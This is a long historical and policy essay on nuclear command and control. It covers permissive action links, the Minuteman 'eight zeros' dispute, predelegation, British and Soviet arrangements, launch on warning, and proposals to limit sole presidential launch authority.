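Before the lock, the law required the president's consent, but anyone with the weapon could ignore the law. Afterwards, the weapon would not work without a code that the president's subordinates controlled. The lock greatly increased negative control over everyone below the code-holder, but it added no protection against a reckless or mistaken decision by the code-holder.

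Even with identical hardware, how much the lock centralizes authority also depends on who holds the code, which Kennedy's memorandum did not specify. The president has a real veto if his headquarters holds it. Wiesner was prepared to let the custodian beside the bomb hold it in an emergency, but that would put the custodian back in control and leave the lock mostly as protection against thieves.

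Even a well-kept code restrains the people holding a weapon only until they receive it. Narang notes that once the lock is open, whoever has the weapon controls it. According to an article in War on the Rocks, American safeguards concentrate on the period before the president authorizes any use, and the danger of an unauthorized launch grows after a first limited strike. Some systems add another barrier. When B-1 bombers stood on nuclear alert, crews unlocked the PALs before takeoff, but a separate coded switch kept them from releasing the weapons until they received an authorization code.

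### When two people share a code

A PAL divides authority only if the code is divided. In Agnew's demonstration lock, each custodian knew two of the four digits, so a disloyal custodian had only 100 possibilities left to try, compared with 10,000 for a stranger. Anderson gives the general rule that if two people each hold half of a code, it must be twice as long to protect against either of them as well as an undivided code protects against a stranger.

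A better method is to give each person a four-digit number and use the last four digits of the two numbers' sum as the code. Someone who knows only one number knows nothing about the code, because every code remains equally likely. Mathematicians later extended this idea to larger groups and called it secret sharing.

Who the two people are also matters. Agnew's custodians belonged to the same unit and would have received their halves of the code through the same chain of command. Splitting the code built the two-person rule into the lock, so neither could unlock the weapon alone, but both would have been carrying out one superior's order. Albert Wohlstetter's suggestion of a separate code for the host country would have divided authority more fully, because the second code-holder would have answered to a different government and could have refused for its own reasons.

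### How a lock can disarm its owner

The military originally objected that a lock might leave weapons useless when they were needed. That objection applies more strongly to the later models, but an owner sometimes wants to make a weapon useless. In the 1960s, troops about to lose a storage site were supposed to blow up the weapons with charges fastened to the casings. Stevens watched them rehearse this in Europe and admired their speed, but on reflection was astonished at how much damage a real mass demolition would have done. A disabling code is a less destructive way to deny weapons to an enemy.

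But an intruder who knows no code can use the same features to disable the weapon, either by entering wrong codes until a category F lock disables it or by deliberately setting off the tamper protection. The weapon then has to go back to the factory, so in a war it might as well have been destroyed. Minuteman's designers refused to let a single crew permanently block a squadron's launch, but the designers of these locks accepted a similar risk for each bomb.

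They had reason to, since the intruder would have to get past guards and a two-person team to reach each weapon, and anyone that close could wreck a bomb whether or not it had a lock. The risk would be much greater if the disabling command worked from a distance, because an enemy who obtained the code could disable many weapons without going near them. Pakistani officials feared that a foreign lock would allow this. A remote option on some PALs is mentioned in at least one published source, which doesn't cover how it works or who controls it.

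## Blank codes, slow installation and delegated authority

A coded lock doesn't stop people who know the code, and Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later a researcher, maintained that every Minuteman crew knew it. *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004) recounts his conversation with Robert McNamara, secretary of defense under Kennedy and Johnson. McNamara thought the locks were essential and believed he had personally seen to them. Blair told him that the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had installed the locks and then set them all to zero. McNamara said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged" and asked who had authorized it.

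### Eight zeros

The lock was a panel in each launch control center with a switch and eight small numbered dials called thumbwheels. The crew had to enable a missile from this panel before it would respond to a launch command, much as the Fletcher committee had proposed in 1961.

Blair presented his documentary evidence in 2015. According to the Minuteman technical manual of June 1973, the thumbwheels were set to 00000000 "under normal conditions". That alone proves little, since an unused combination lock might well rest at zero. The launch checklist in the same manual is stronger evidence, because a crew member turns the switch 45 degrees to "enable" at step five and no earlier step has anyone dial in a code. Blair recalled that the crew had to check that nobody had moved a wheel off zero by mistake.

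By March 1978 the manual had a new step, in which a crew member dialed in an "unlock code" before turning the switch. Blair found no mention of such codes in earlier editions, which went back to 1962. He also quoted SAC's declassified history of 1977, which describes a project to end each control center's "independent launch capability" by removing the enable code from the center. This is his best evidence, because SAC's historians wrote it decades before the dispute. The passage does not mention zeros, but it confirms that crews before 1977 had everything they needed to enable their missiles.

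The case is weaker for the 1960s than for the 1970s because Blair joined the force too late to see the earlier period himself. For those years he relied on other former officers and on the absence of unlock codes from the old manuals.

Press reports eventually led the House Armed Services Committee to ask whether the story was true. The military replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'*. Blair's version of the sentence also denies that the code was ever used to launch one. Commonplace Facts (2020), a history blog, quotes more of the reply, in which the military explained that a missile must first be enabled, and then two control centers must command it to launch, using codes that the centers do not store.

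The denial contradicts the statement that the code enabling the missiles was eight zeros. By Blair's account, the Air Force also told Congress in the document that crews in the 1970s already needed a code from higher authority before they could launch. That contradicts his central claim, but it also conflicts with SAC's own history, in which the control centers kept the enable code until the 1977 change. In the passages made public, the Air Force did not deny that the thumbwheels had once been set to zero or that SAC had replaced the panels in 1977.

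The sentence about eight zeros could even be literally true. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available for transmission to the missiles. If the equipment stored that code as some other string of digits, the zeros were only the dial position that released it. Blair and the Air Force would then disagree about that sentence only over what to call the zeros, and the crew could enable the missiles either way.

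Popular accounts also overstate the case when they call 00000000 the launch code. The rules still required an authenticated order, and the equipment still required two keys and normally a second center's vote. The system lacked a technical barrier against crews who agreed to launch without an order. Four officers in two centers could apparently have fired a squadron's missiles, and the eight-digit code would not have delayed them.

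### Rivet Save and the sleeping crews

SAC changed the panels under a program called Rivet Save, which began as an effort to save money by reducing the number of missile crews. Each remaining crew would have to go on alert more often, so SAC decided to let one officer sleep during a shift. This conflicted with the two-person rule, because a sleeping officer cannot see a colleague's wrong act. Blair says crews had been sleeping on duty all along and the Air Force had ignored it. But to permit it openly, SAC needed another safeguard to replace the second officer's watch.

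It removed the enable code from the control center and installed a new panel that would enable the missiles only after the crew dialed in a code sent from outside as part of the launch order. This stronger lock compensated for a weaker two-person rule.

This change probably improved protection against unauthorized launch. An officer awake beside a sleeping colleague might have found a way to trick or threaten him, and two officers who conspired had faced no lock. After 1977, neither a lone officer nor a conspiring pair could enable a missile without the code. But the second officer had also guarded against tampering and careless mistakes, and a code held at a distant headquarters could not help anyone notice a broken seal.

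Falling asleep remained a serious offense for crews in charge of code material. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that three members of a Minuteman crew at Minot fell asleep in a rest area while they still had classified launch code devices. The Air Force removed them from missile duty, reprimanded them in writing and docked their pay for two months. It also disciplined six other officers, including two squadron commanders.

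Leaving a panel at zero avoided the work of maintaining real codes. The Air Force later changed the Minuteman launch codes every year, which meant opening each missile site for up to 20 hours and posting extra guards, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

Blair had campaigned for working locks since he left the Air Force in 1974, first by letter and then through members of Congress. In 1977 he and Garry Brewer published an article arguing that terrorists who seized a control center might be able to launch its missiles. His 2004 essay goes straight from that article to the activation of the locks, as if one had led to the other. The campaign may have helped, but SAC's history attributes the change to the plan to let crews sleep. SAC adopted the locks, which McNamara had considered essential in the 1960s, once they could save it money.

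### The locks that were not there in 1974

Kennedy's order of June 1962 covered all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, and his science adviser expected the work to take until August 1964. The Department of Defense's *Letter to McGeorge Bundy from the Deputy Secretary of Defense* (1964), sent to the White House that July, enclosed modified installation schedules, so officials were still revising the schedules a month before the work was originally expected to finish.

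Ten years later, in 1974, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger learned that many tactical nuclear weapons still had no PALs, according to the memoirs of Thomas Reed, a later secretary of the Air Force. Reed wrote that Schlesinger found this out during an armed quarrel between two NATO members, and that some of those countries' commanders wanted the weapons. Reed did not name the countries, but the date leaves little doubt that he meant Greece and Turkey, where the United States kept nuclear weapons. In July 1974 the military government in Greece engineered a coup in Cyprus, and Turkey invaded the island in response.

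The official record supports the general account but does not confirm the detail about the locks. In the OSD Historical Office's *The Cyprus Crisis and Discord along NATO's Southern Flank*, a Pentagon history, censors have blacked out part of an order that Schlesinger gave as Turkish troops landed. The legible part concerns aircraft in Greece and Turkey and surface-to-air missiles in Greece, which would fit an order to take nuclear weapons off them. According to the National Security Archive (2019), Secretary of State Henry Kissinger assured the British foreign secretary at the time that the weapons in both countries "had been secured". "Secured" could mean anything from posting extra guards to removing the weapons from the aircraft.

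The danger continued after the fighting. Congress cut off military aid to Turkey in February 1975, and Turkey began closing American bases. At a White House meeting that August, General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that "a couple of Turks wandered into these areas" during the takeover, apparently meaning the weapon storage sites. Schlesinger said that if there were a "nasty incident", the United States would tell the Turkish government there had been some mistake and get the weapons out. His plan relied on Turkish cooperation when relations were poor, and a good lock would have given him more time if that cooperation failed.

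By Reed's account, it took two more years to finish fitting PALs. Even then, many were simple. In 1981 mechanical combination locks, the oldest type, still protected about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe. A report that every weapon had a lock would have been accurate but given little indication of how long a thief would need to open one.

*Mad Fiction* (Blair, 2014) explains that SAC's bombs had working PALs while in storage, which would have protected a stolen bomb. When crews loaded the bombs onto alert aircraft, they set these locks to zero and relied on a coded switch in the cockpit. The switch controlled only the bomb bay, so it would not have protected a bomb removed from the aircraft.

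### Submarines and the British exception

American submarines went longest without coded control. The Navy could justify this because an enemy was unlikely to capture a submarine at sea, no foreign custodians handled its weapons, and radio contact with a submerged boat was uncertain. It relied instead on the number of people who had to take part in a launch. Some naval weapons, such as nuclear depth charges, did have PALs, but crews activated them only when the weapons came ashore. In 1997 the Navy was still planning to add a coded control to its ballistic missile submarines, twenty years after SAC had changed the Minuteman panels.

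Britain never added permissive action links to its nuclear weapons. In 1966 Solly Zuckerman, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the defence secretary, Denis Healey, that the government would need to be certain of "ironclad" control over its weapons. According to the writer P. D. Smith, the Royal Navy objected that it would be "invidious to suggest" that senior officers might defy clear orders. This was a poor argument, because a lock also guards against thieves and the rare officer who does not deserve the trust.

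*British Nuclear Security Kind of Slipshod* (Schneier, 2007) reports that until 1998, anyone with access to a Royal Air Force nuclear bomb could open a panel with a coin and arm the weapon with a bicycle lock key, without a code or a second person. The BBC publicized these arrangements in November 2007 and reported that submarine commanders could in theory launch without a code from the prime minister's office. *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (AFP, 2007) reports that the defence ministry stood by its safeguards.

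John Gower, a retired rear admiral who had been the ministry's senior policy officer for nuclear command, made a better argument for the British system in *United Kingdom* (2019). He explained that each prime minister writes a sealed letter to the commander of every missile submarine. The commander may open it only after a long series of checks has led him to conclude that an attack has destroyed both the government and its means of sending orders. The letter might contain an order to retaliate, which he could not carry out if the missiles needed a code from London. The submarines therefore have no PALs and sail with all the information needed for a launch.

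Britain uses two-person procedures instead. Once the prime minister has authenticated an order, two operators handle it at every stage. Aboard the submarine, two officers other than the captain authenticate the message and decode it with two separate sets of cryptographic material, which match the sets used in London. These procedures make an order very hard to forge, but they cannot physically prevent a crew from launching without one. The British system also has nothing equivalent to the second control center in a Minuteman squadron.

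### Authority given in advance

A sealed letter is one way to prepare for a leader's death. American presidents used another, predelegation, which began with air defense. In 1955 a panel under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded that there would be too little time to get President Eisenhower's permission after radar detected Soviet bombers. It recommended "advance authority" to fire nuclear antiaircraft weapons. The panel thought the danger to people below was small, because the weapons had low yields and would explode high up. Eisenhower approved this authority in April 1956. By 1961 such weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American arsenal, according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010).

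Eisenhower then extended the principle. He signed general guidelines in May 1957 and approved detailed instructions in late 1959 for the heads of SAC, the European Command and the Atlantic Command, among others. The rules had hardly changed by September 1964, when McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, summarized them. The rules in his summary, which the National Security Archive later published, allowed the following:

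| Circumstance | What a senior commander could do |
|---|---|
| Bombers approach the United States, or a submarine is about to fire missiles at it | Use nuclear weapons against them in the upper atmosphere or at sea, without consulting the president |
| Soviet forces attack American forces overseas, and the commander cannot reach the president or must act at once to avert a catastrophic defeat | Use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but not against Soviet territory |
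| Soviet strategic forces attack the United States, and nobody can reach the president | The head of SAC orders an attack on Soviet territory |

The second row is the most permissive. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, notes that the instructions did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on forces overseas. If Soviet tanks had overrun the American army in West Germany, the commander in Europe could have been the first to use nuclear weapons.

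Eisenhower saw the risk and reviewed the drafts himself. He wanted to prevent anyone from assuming the authority "through accident or misinformation", and thought that giving it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". The authority was to last only until the commander could reach the president or a successor. At most six or seven commanders were to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. An early draft, *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (1957), limited commanders to the size and number of weapons necessary and required an immediate report to the president. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* added that the commander should warn the crews of retaliatory aircraft that they might be recalled before reaching their targets.

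These limits depended on the judgment of the commander, who would decide whether an attack was major and whether he had tried hard enough to reach the White House. Kennedy's advisers feared the arrangement would lead to an unauthorized launch and wanted to end it. By Blair's account, Kennedy hesitated to overrule Eisenhower, a revered former general, and neither revoked the letters nor issued new ones. General Thomas Power, who led SAC during the Cuban missile crisis, believed he still had the authority. A general who had served under Power later said he used to worry that Power was not stable.

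Johnson approved essentially the same instructions in March 1964, then denied during that year's election campaign that any such authority existed. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record. *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (National Security Archive, 1998) gave the public its first documentary proof.

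Presidents accepted these risks because they feared an attack on the leadership. Declassified Cold War studies concluded that a few Soviet weapons could kill American leaders and destroy their means of sending orders. Missiles from a submarine near the coast could have arrived in about six minutes. If the generals can retaliate anyway, an enemy gains much less by killing the president. Soviet leaders had the same fear but would not give their generals such authority. They dug deep command bunkers and built a "dead hand" system to automate retaliation.

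Predelegation also affects who must hold the codes, because a general authorized to order a strike cannot use that authority without a way to unlock the missiles. After 1977, every headquarters that might have to order a Minuteman launch in the president's place presumably needed the unlock code. Rivet Save therefore moved the power to enable missiles from about a hundred control centers to a much smaller number of headquarters, but probably not to the president alone.

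### Readiness, secrecy and the operators' case

The all-zero codes, the missing locks and the loosely supervised delegation had much the same cause. The officers who operated the safeguards were judged mainly on readiness. A missile that failed to respond in an exercise would count against its unit at once, but no unit could get credit for an unauthorized launch that never happened. The duty officers Ellsberg met in the Pacific had also put readiness first.

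People outside these units had little chance of noticing. In Washington's records, a lock set to zero looked the same as one with a secret code, and McNamara had no reason to ask which he had. An inspector could have found the zeros in minutes by reading the launch checklist, but SAC guarded its procedures closely. Until the 1980s it did not let even senior civilians examine the "black book" from which a president would choose a nuclear attack. The Air Force's public assurances were little help. In 1962 it called Minuteman perfectly safe, although its own crew manual warned of an alarm after which "a single error or additional malfunction" could start a countdown.

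Military leaders could be just as poorly informed about the forces under them. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Joint Chiefs restricted air defenses around Florida to conventional weapons unless there were signs of a wider attack. General John Gerhart, who commanded North American air defense, reminded them that most Nike-Hercules antiaircraft batteries had no conventional warheads. A general in the Pentagon's war room had to ask his staff whether this was true, and they reported that 34 sites had two conventional warheads each. The battalion on its way to Florida did carry conventional warheads, but elsewhere, earlier decisions about equipment had left the Joint Chiefs with much less choice in a crisis than they thought they had.

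The operators nevertheless had a serious case, because they could not launch locked missiles without the code and had good reason to doubt that it would arrive. Blair himself served in the unit that flew SAC's airborne command post, and recalled that few people there expected it to survive a nuclear attack or reach all the forces by radio. In the 1980s he studied the command system for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, and the Los Angeles Times' *Panic at the Pentagon* reported that he found it frighteningly vulnerable. Minuteman had grown to 1,000 missiles, and all of them could have been unusable if the only people with the unlock code had died in the first minutes of a war. Locks intended to prevent an unauthorized launch could therefore have made a deliberate attack more likely, by giving an enemy a reason to strike the headquarters.

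This argument justifies keeping copies of the code at several headquarters that could survive an attack, but not giving it to every crew. A Minuteman crew was never supposed to fire without an order, and since 1977 the order has carried the code, in a message about as long as a tweet. A crew that receives the order intact therefore also receives the code, and if no order arrives, the lock prevents only a launch that the rules already forbade. The lock does add some risk that a garbled message or a mistake at the thumbwheels will prevent a properly ordered launch, which SAC accepted once it had a reason to.

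How long a force can safely delay a launch also depends on where its weapons are. In the 1990s a Pentagon investigation found that hackers could have taken over a radio transmitter used to send launch orders to Trident submarines. The Navy changed its procedures so that crews would no longer act immediately on an unexpected launch order. A hidden submarine can wait while its officers confirm that the order is genuine. The Air Force did not adopt the same precaution for Minuteman, because a surprise attack might have destroyed the missiles while their crews waited.

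## Who may give the order

The president of the United States can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement, even if every adviser in the room objects (Knight-Boyle 2025, *All the King's Weapons*). Analysts call this power sole authority. Two-person rules, launch votes and coded locks restrain everyone below the president. A submarine crew that pauses over an unexpected launch order is checking where the order came from.

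### How Truman took the decision

The first atomic bombings did not depend on sole authority. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, approved the written order of July 1945, and President Truman never signed it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project and drafted the order, later described Truman's part as a decision not to upset existing plans. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States also needed British consent to use the bomb against another country, which Britain gave in July 1945.

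On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman reserved for himself the decision to use another atomic bomb. Groves had reported that the next one would be ready in about a week, and Marshall told him not to release it without the president's express authority. Truman told his cabinet that he could not bear the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people.

This became a formal rule three years later. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, a history published by The President and the Bomb, recounts that in May 1948 the secretary of the Army, Kenneth Royall, asked who was entitled to authorize an atomic attack. Royall thought it might be the Joint Chiefs of Staff, acting on their own initiative. The State Department answered that the question had never officially come before it. That September the National Security Council adopted a paper, NSC-30, that left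 the decision to the president.

In 1950 the White House said that, "by law", only the president could authorize the use of the atomic bomb, but no statute gave him that exclusive authority. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 let the president transfer bombs to the armed forces but did not specify who could order their use. Later officials have based the president's authority on his constitutional role as commander in chief. In 1962 President Kennedy told the Danish foreign minister that there was no logical reason for the president to make this decision, and that history had given him that power.

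Truman wanted sole authority to use the bomb because he thought the military would treat it as an ordinary weapon, whereas he saw it as one that wiped out "women and children and unarmed people". His sole authority was therefore a safeguard against generals who might use the bomb too readily. Nobody in 1948 seems to have worried that a president might do the same, and the arrangement did not protect against it.

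### What the checks establish

A president who wants to order a strike calls the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. The officer in charge reads out a challenge code, and the president answers from a card that the National Security Agency issues. The answer may be as short as two letters, according to *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019). The center then turns the order into a coded message, which it could send within about a minute to the crews, who authenticate it.

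These steps check only whether the order is genuine, not whether it is wise. Lewis and Tertrais conclude that the secretary of defense may give an opinion but has no veto, although many people believe the secretary must also confirm the order. A Pentagon official testified in 2017 that the chain of command runs through the secretary, but William Perry, a former secretary, says the order can go directly to the commanders and that the secretary cannot stop it.

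American officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order. General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president had unexpectedly called for a strike, he would have asked his own operations center what was going on and then told the president that he needed more information. General John Hyten, another former head of the command, said that senior officers would respond to an illegal order by offering legal alternatives. The Congressional Research Service also thinks that legal doubts would be more likely to change an order than stop it.

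Such questions could slow down a president who wanted to start a nuclear war on an ordinary day, when no incoming attack would force a quick answer. They would help much less during a war. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that there isn't much protection against a president who is erratic in wartime. He reckoned that a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians could be legally proportionate if it would save 170 million Americans. Lawyers also review the standard attack options in advance, so a president who chose one would be giving an order that the military already considered lawful in at least some circumstances, even if it was a terrible decision.

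### Harold Hering's question

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, a veteran Air Force pilot training for missile duty, asked how he would know that an order to fire was lawful and came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off duty and later discharged him. According to the editorial *America should not rule out using nuclear weapons first* (2019), the Air Force cited his "mental and moral reservations" as the reason.

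The Air Force had a serious argument for not letting him decide. A launch officer underground knows almost nothing about why an order has arrived, or even whether an attack is under way. If every crew made its own judgment, the missiles might not be launched when properly ordered, and an enemy could count on that. A few refusals would not have stopped a launch anyway. Two of a squadron's five crews are enough to launch, so the other three crews, six of the ten officers, could all refuse without preventing it.

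Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, accepts that an officer in Hering's position should not make this judgment, but asks who should. If people feel safe because they expect some senior officer to refuse a mad order, he sees no good reason to leave that power informal. The government could publicly either give somebody that power or say that nobody has it.

### Schlesinger and Milley

Senior officials have twice improvised a check on the president's authority to order a nuclear strike. In November 1973 President Nixon told a group of congressmen that he could pick up a telephone and 25 minutes later 70 million people would be dead. The following summer, as the Watergate scandal was ending his presidency, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger reportedly told military officials to get his approval, or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger's, before acting on a nuclear order from Nixon.

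In January 2021, after a crowd of President Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, took the milder step of telling officers in the nuclear command system to call him if an order came. He also assured his Chinese counterpart that the United States was not planning an attack. In a memorandum to Congress that September, Milley wrote that he was in the "chain of communication" for a nuclear order but not in the chain of command. His role was to help authenticate the order and make sure the president was fully informed. On this account, he was reminding officers of a procedure that already included him, whereas Schlesinger had asked for a power of approval that no rule gave him.

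The officers had no duty to obey an instruction from Schlesinger or Milley over the president's, and even if they had called, the two men might have had no legal means of blocking the order. The national security experts Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman object that relying on military disobedience without clear legal backing is unreliable and sets a bad constitutional precedent. Wellerstein adds that a military veto would undermine civilian control, which American officers believe in so firmly that they would hesitate to use the veto.

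An officer who has been privately told to make a call first must also choose between that instruction and a valid order, perhaps during a real attack, when time is short. The check ends when the official who set it up leaves office. Schlesinger and Milley may well have made those weeks safer, but a later president could appoint people who would not do the same.

### States that describe a shared decision

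Some other nuclear states say that more than one person takes part in the decision. India announced in 2003 that only the Political Council of its Nuclear Command Authority could authorize nuclear use. The prime minister chairs the council, and Wellerstein treats the power to order nuclear use as the prime minister's. It is unclear whether the other members could outvote the prime minister or only advise. Pakistan has a similar body, whose leadership passed from the president to the prime minister in 2010.

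Elsewhere the second role belongs to a particular official. In one description of the French system, the president has half of the codes and the head of the president's military staff has the other half. Israel may require the prime minister and the defense minister to agree. When the prime minister is also the defense minister, as has often happened, another minister reportedly takes the second role. China is believed to require the heads of two committees to agree, but the same person leads both, so in practice one person can give the order, as in the United States. Israel's reported rule is the better design because it requires two people even when one holds both offices.

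Russia has up to three briefcases, each called a Cheget. The president and the defense minister have one each, and the chief of the General Staff probably has the third. Wellerstein says at least two of the three must authorize a strike, though he does not know whether the president must be one of them. If not, two of the president's subordinates could order a nuclear attack. Lewis and Tertrais, more cautiously, report that the three leaders prepare the authorization together, but that the General Staff has the launch codes and the briefcases are only communication devices, neither necessary nor sufficient for a launch.

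### The briefcases in August 1991

On 18 August 1991, senior Soviet officials began a coup by confining President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday house in Crimea and cutting off his communications. The officers who carried his nuclear briefcase lost contact with Moscow, and the military soon took the briefcase. Dmitry Yazov, the defense minister and a leader of the coup, had the second briefcase. Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, had the third, and his loyalties were unclear. For about three days, people with no right to order a nuclear strike had the means to do so, while Gorbachev, the only person with an undisputed right, did not.

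According to Bruce Blair, the commanders of the rocket forces, the air force and the navy agreed among themselves not to carry out any nuclear order from the plotters. The coup collapsed on 21 August. There is no good evidence that its leaders considered using nuclear weapons, so nobody tested the agreement.

The commanders were in a stronger position than Schlesinger had been. Lewis and Tertrais explain that until at least the early 1990s, the General Staff and the service commanders each had to send a separate code to the forces. The second code was meant to help prove that an order was genuine, but it also let the commanders block a launch by not sending theirs. Normally they would have been expected to pass on a proper order without judging it. In the coup they had to decide who was entitled to give one, which they could not determine from a code.

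The three commanders' private agreement to ignore the coup leaders was reassuring only because they sided with Gorbachev, the lawful president, when they could also have agreed to ignore him.

### What Perimeter delegates

Eisenhower prepared for the loss of the leadership by giving generals authority in advance. The Soviet Union built Perimeter for the same purpose, though it is less automatic than its nickname, the "dead hand", suggests. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system in the 1980s, but Lewis and Tertrais say nobody ever put one into service.

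Officers on duty can use Perimeter to order a nuclear launch only if three conditions are met: the Kremlin or the General Staff has activated it, nuclear weapons have exploded on Russian territory, and the system has lost all contact with the political and military leadership. The officers launch special rockets that broadcast the order in flight to the surviving nuclear forces. The leaders decide beforehand that Russia should retaliate if they are dead, and a few fairly junior officers carry out that decision.

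These officers have less freedom than Eisenhower's generals because Perimeter's conditions are closer to plain facts and leave less to their judgment. But a single explosion at a command center could meet two of those conditions if it also destroyed the center's communications. The officers would then be the last protection against this common-cause failure, and they would be cut off from anyone who could explain what had happened.

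Perimeter may also make a hasty decision less likely. A leader who trusts the system can wait out a doubtful warning, because retaliation will follow even if the warning is true and the leader dies. This benefit depends on the leader believing that the system works, and nobody can fully test the system.

### Launch on warning

American presidents have less reason to wait, because Russia knows where their land-based missile silos are and the missiles may not survive an attack. Under the option called launch on warning, the president would fire them after sensors detect an attack but before the warheads land.

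A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half as long. Satellites detect the heat of a launch almost at once, but ground radars may not confirm it for about another 10 minutes. Officers then have to assess the data, reach the president and explain the options. Minuteman crews need at least two minutes to fire after they receive an order. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that this leaves the president less than 10 minutes to understand the situation and decide. President Reagan wrote in his memoirs of having six minutes to respond to "a blip on a radar scope", and wondered how anyone could apply reason at such a time.

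Warnings are sometimes false. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly told the whole state that a missile was on its way. The agency took 38 minutes to correct this by text message, longer than a missile from Russia would take to arrive. The military's sensors had detected nothing, so the mistake did not threaten to start a war. During a serious crisis, officials might have been slower to dismiss the warning.

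Making the land-based missiles slower to fire would give the president more time. Joan Rohlfing, the president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, recommended this in a hearing published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Outside Perspectives on Nuclear Deterrence Policy and Posture Update* (2019). She wanted Russia to do the same. The committee's chairman, Adam Smith, recalled that Jim Mattis, a former secretary of defense, had said that giving up these missiles would greatly reduce the risk of miscalculation. Mac Thornberry, the senior Republican, thought credibility was the more urgent problem, since allies who doubted the American deterrent might consider other options.

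The main argument for making missiles slower to launch is that the United States does not need to retaliate at once. Its submarines at sea would survive a first strike, and its bombers could take off early and return if the alarm was false. Weaver objects that Minuteman's guidance system was built to run all the time and often fails to restart after maintenance, so nobody knows how many missiles would work again after being shut down. Weaver also argues that in a crisis both countries would race to put their missiles back on alert, which would give whoever finished first a reason to attack. The second objection is stronger, because the first applies mainly to turning the guidance off, and there are other ways to delay a launch, such as locking missiles in their safe position by hand.

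### Requiring a second official's consent

Other reformers would leave the missiles as they are but change who must agree to launch them. Together, Wellerstein and Knight-Boyle describe most of the main proposals.

| Proposal | Who would have to agree | When |
|---|---|---|
| Representative Ron Dellums, 1972 | Congress | First use |
| Jeremy Stone, 1975 | A majority of a committee of congressional leaders | First use |
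| Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter | The next two people in the line of succession | Any use, unless they cannot be reached in time |
| Betts and Waxman, 2017 | The secretary of defense, on whether the order is valid, and the attorney general, on whether it is legal | Any use except under enemy attack |
| Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, most recently January 2025 | Congress | First use |
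| Representative Scott Peters, May 2025 | The secretary of defense, who would certify to Congress that the order is valid and legal | First use |

A weaker U.S. House bill, *H.R. 8902* (2022), would only have required the secretary of defense to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order without a declaration of war.

The constitutional objection is that an unelected official should not have a veto over the commander in chief. Wellerstein replies that the Constitution divides war powers between the president and Congress and does not mention nuclear weapons, so the law is less settled than either side suggests. The objection is also stronger against some proposals than others. The secretary of defense and the attorney general are unelected, and they are poor checks because the president chooses them and can dismiss them. The vice president and the speaker of the House, normally the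 next two in line for the presidency, have both won elections, and the president cannot dismiss either. But giving the speaker a say in a military order raises a separate problem, because the speaker belongs to the legislature.

Critics also worry that requiring a second official's agreement would weaken deterrence. An enemy might hope to prevent retaliation by killing that official, or might doubt that two people would agree to retaliate. Participants in a discussion described by CSIS, a Washington research institute, raised this concern about "dual-key" arrangements with cabinet members or congressional leaders. One answer is to let the president act alone if the second official is dead or out of reach. Someone other than the president would then have to confirm that the official was unavailable, or a president could avoid the check by not making the call. Wellerstein points out that commanders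 once made much the same argument against coded locks, and the United States adopted the locks anyway.

The objection that shared authority is too slow is decisive for an incoming attack. If the president has less than 10 minutes to decide, there is no time to persuade anyone else, and people who question sole authority accept this, according to the Congressional Research Service. Most proposals therefore cover only first use, when the president usually has hours or days. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, likewise thinks Congress might be able to restrain a first strike but is unlikely to change the rules for retaliation.

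This limit creates difficult borderline cases. Wellerstein asks whether a nuclear terrorist attack, or a small hostile state's launch of one missile that failed in flight, would free the president to respond without any check. He also doubts that anyone who wants Congress to vote on first use expects it ever to approve, so he regards such bills as, in effect, a ban on first use. Asking Congress for permission could itself set off an international crisis.

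Knight-Boyle concludes against general proposals for two-person control because the United States might be unable to respond to an attack if the two officials disagreed. She suggests that sole authority may be the best available way to control nuclear weapons, which she considers a reason to eliminate them. War on the Rocks' *Donald Trump and Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* also calls multiple authorization a bad idea, but acknowledges that the alternative may leave an unstable president in control.

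The objection that two officials might disagree is convincing for retaliation but much weaker for first use. If they cannot agree to start a nuclear war, the United States does not start one, and it still has its conventional forces and the ability to retaliate. Their disagreement could do real harm if an ally was losing a war and depended on an American nuclear threat. But supporters of sole authority need to show that this harm outweighs the risk of one person deciding badly.

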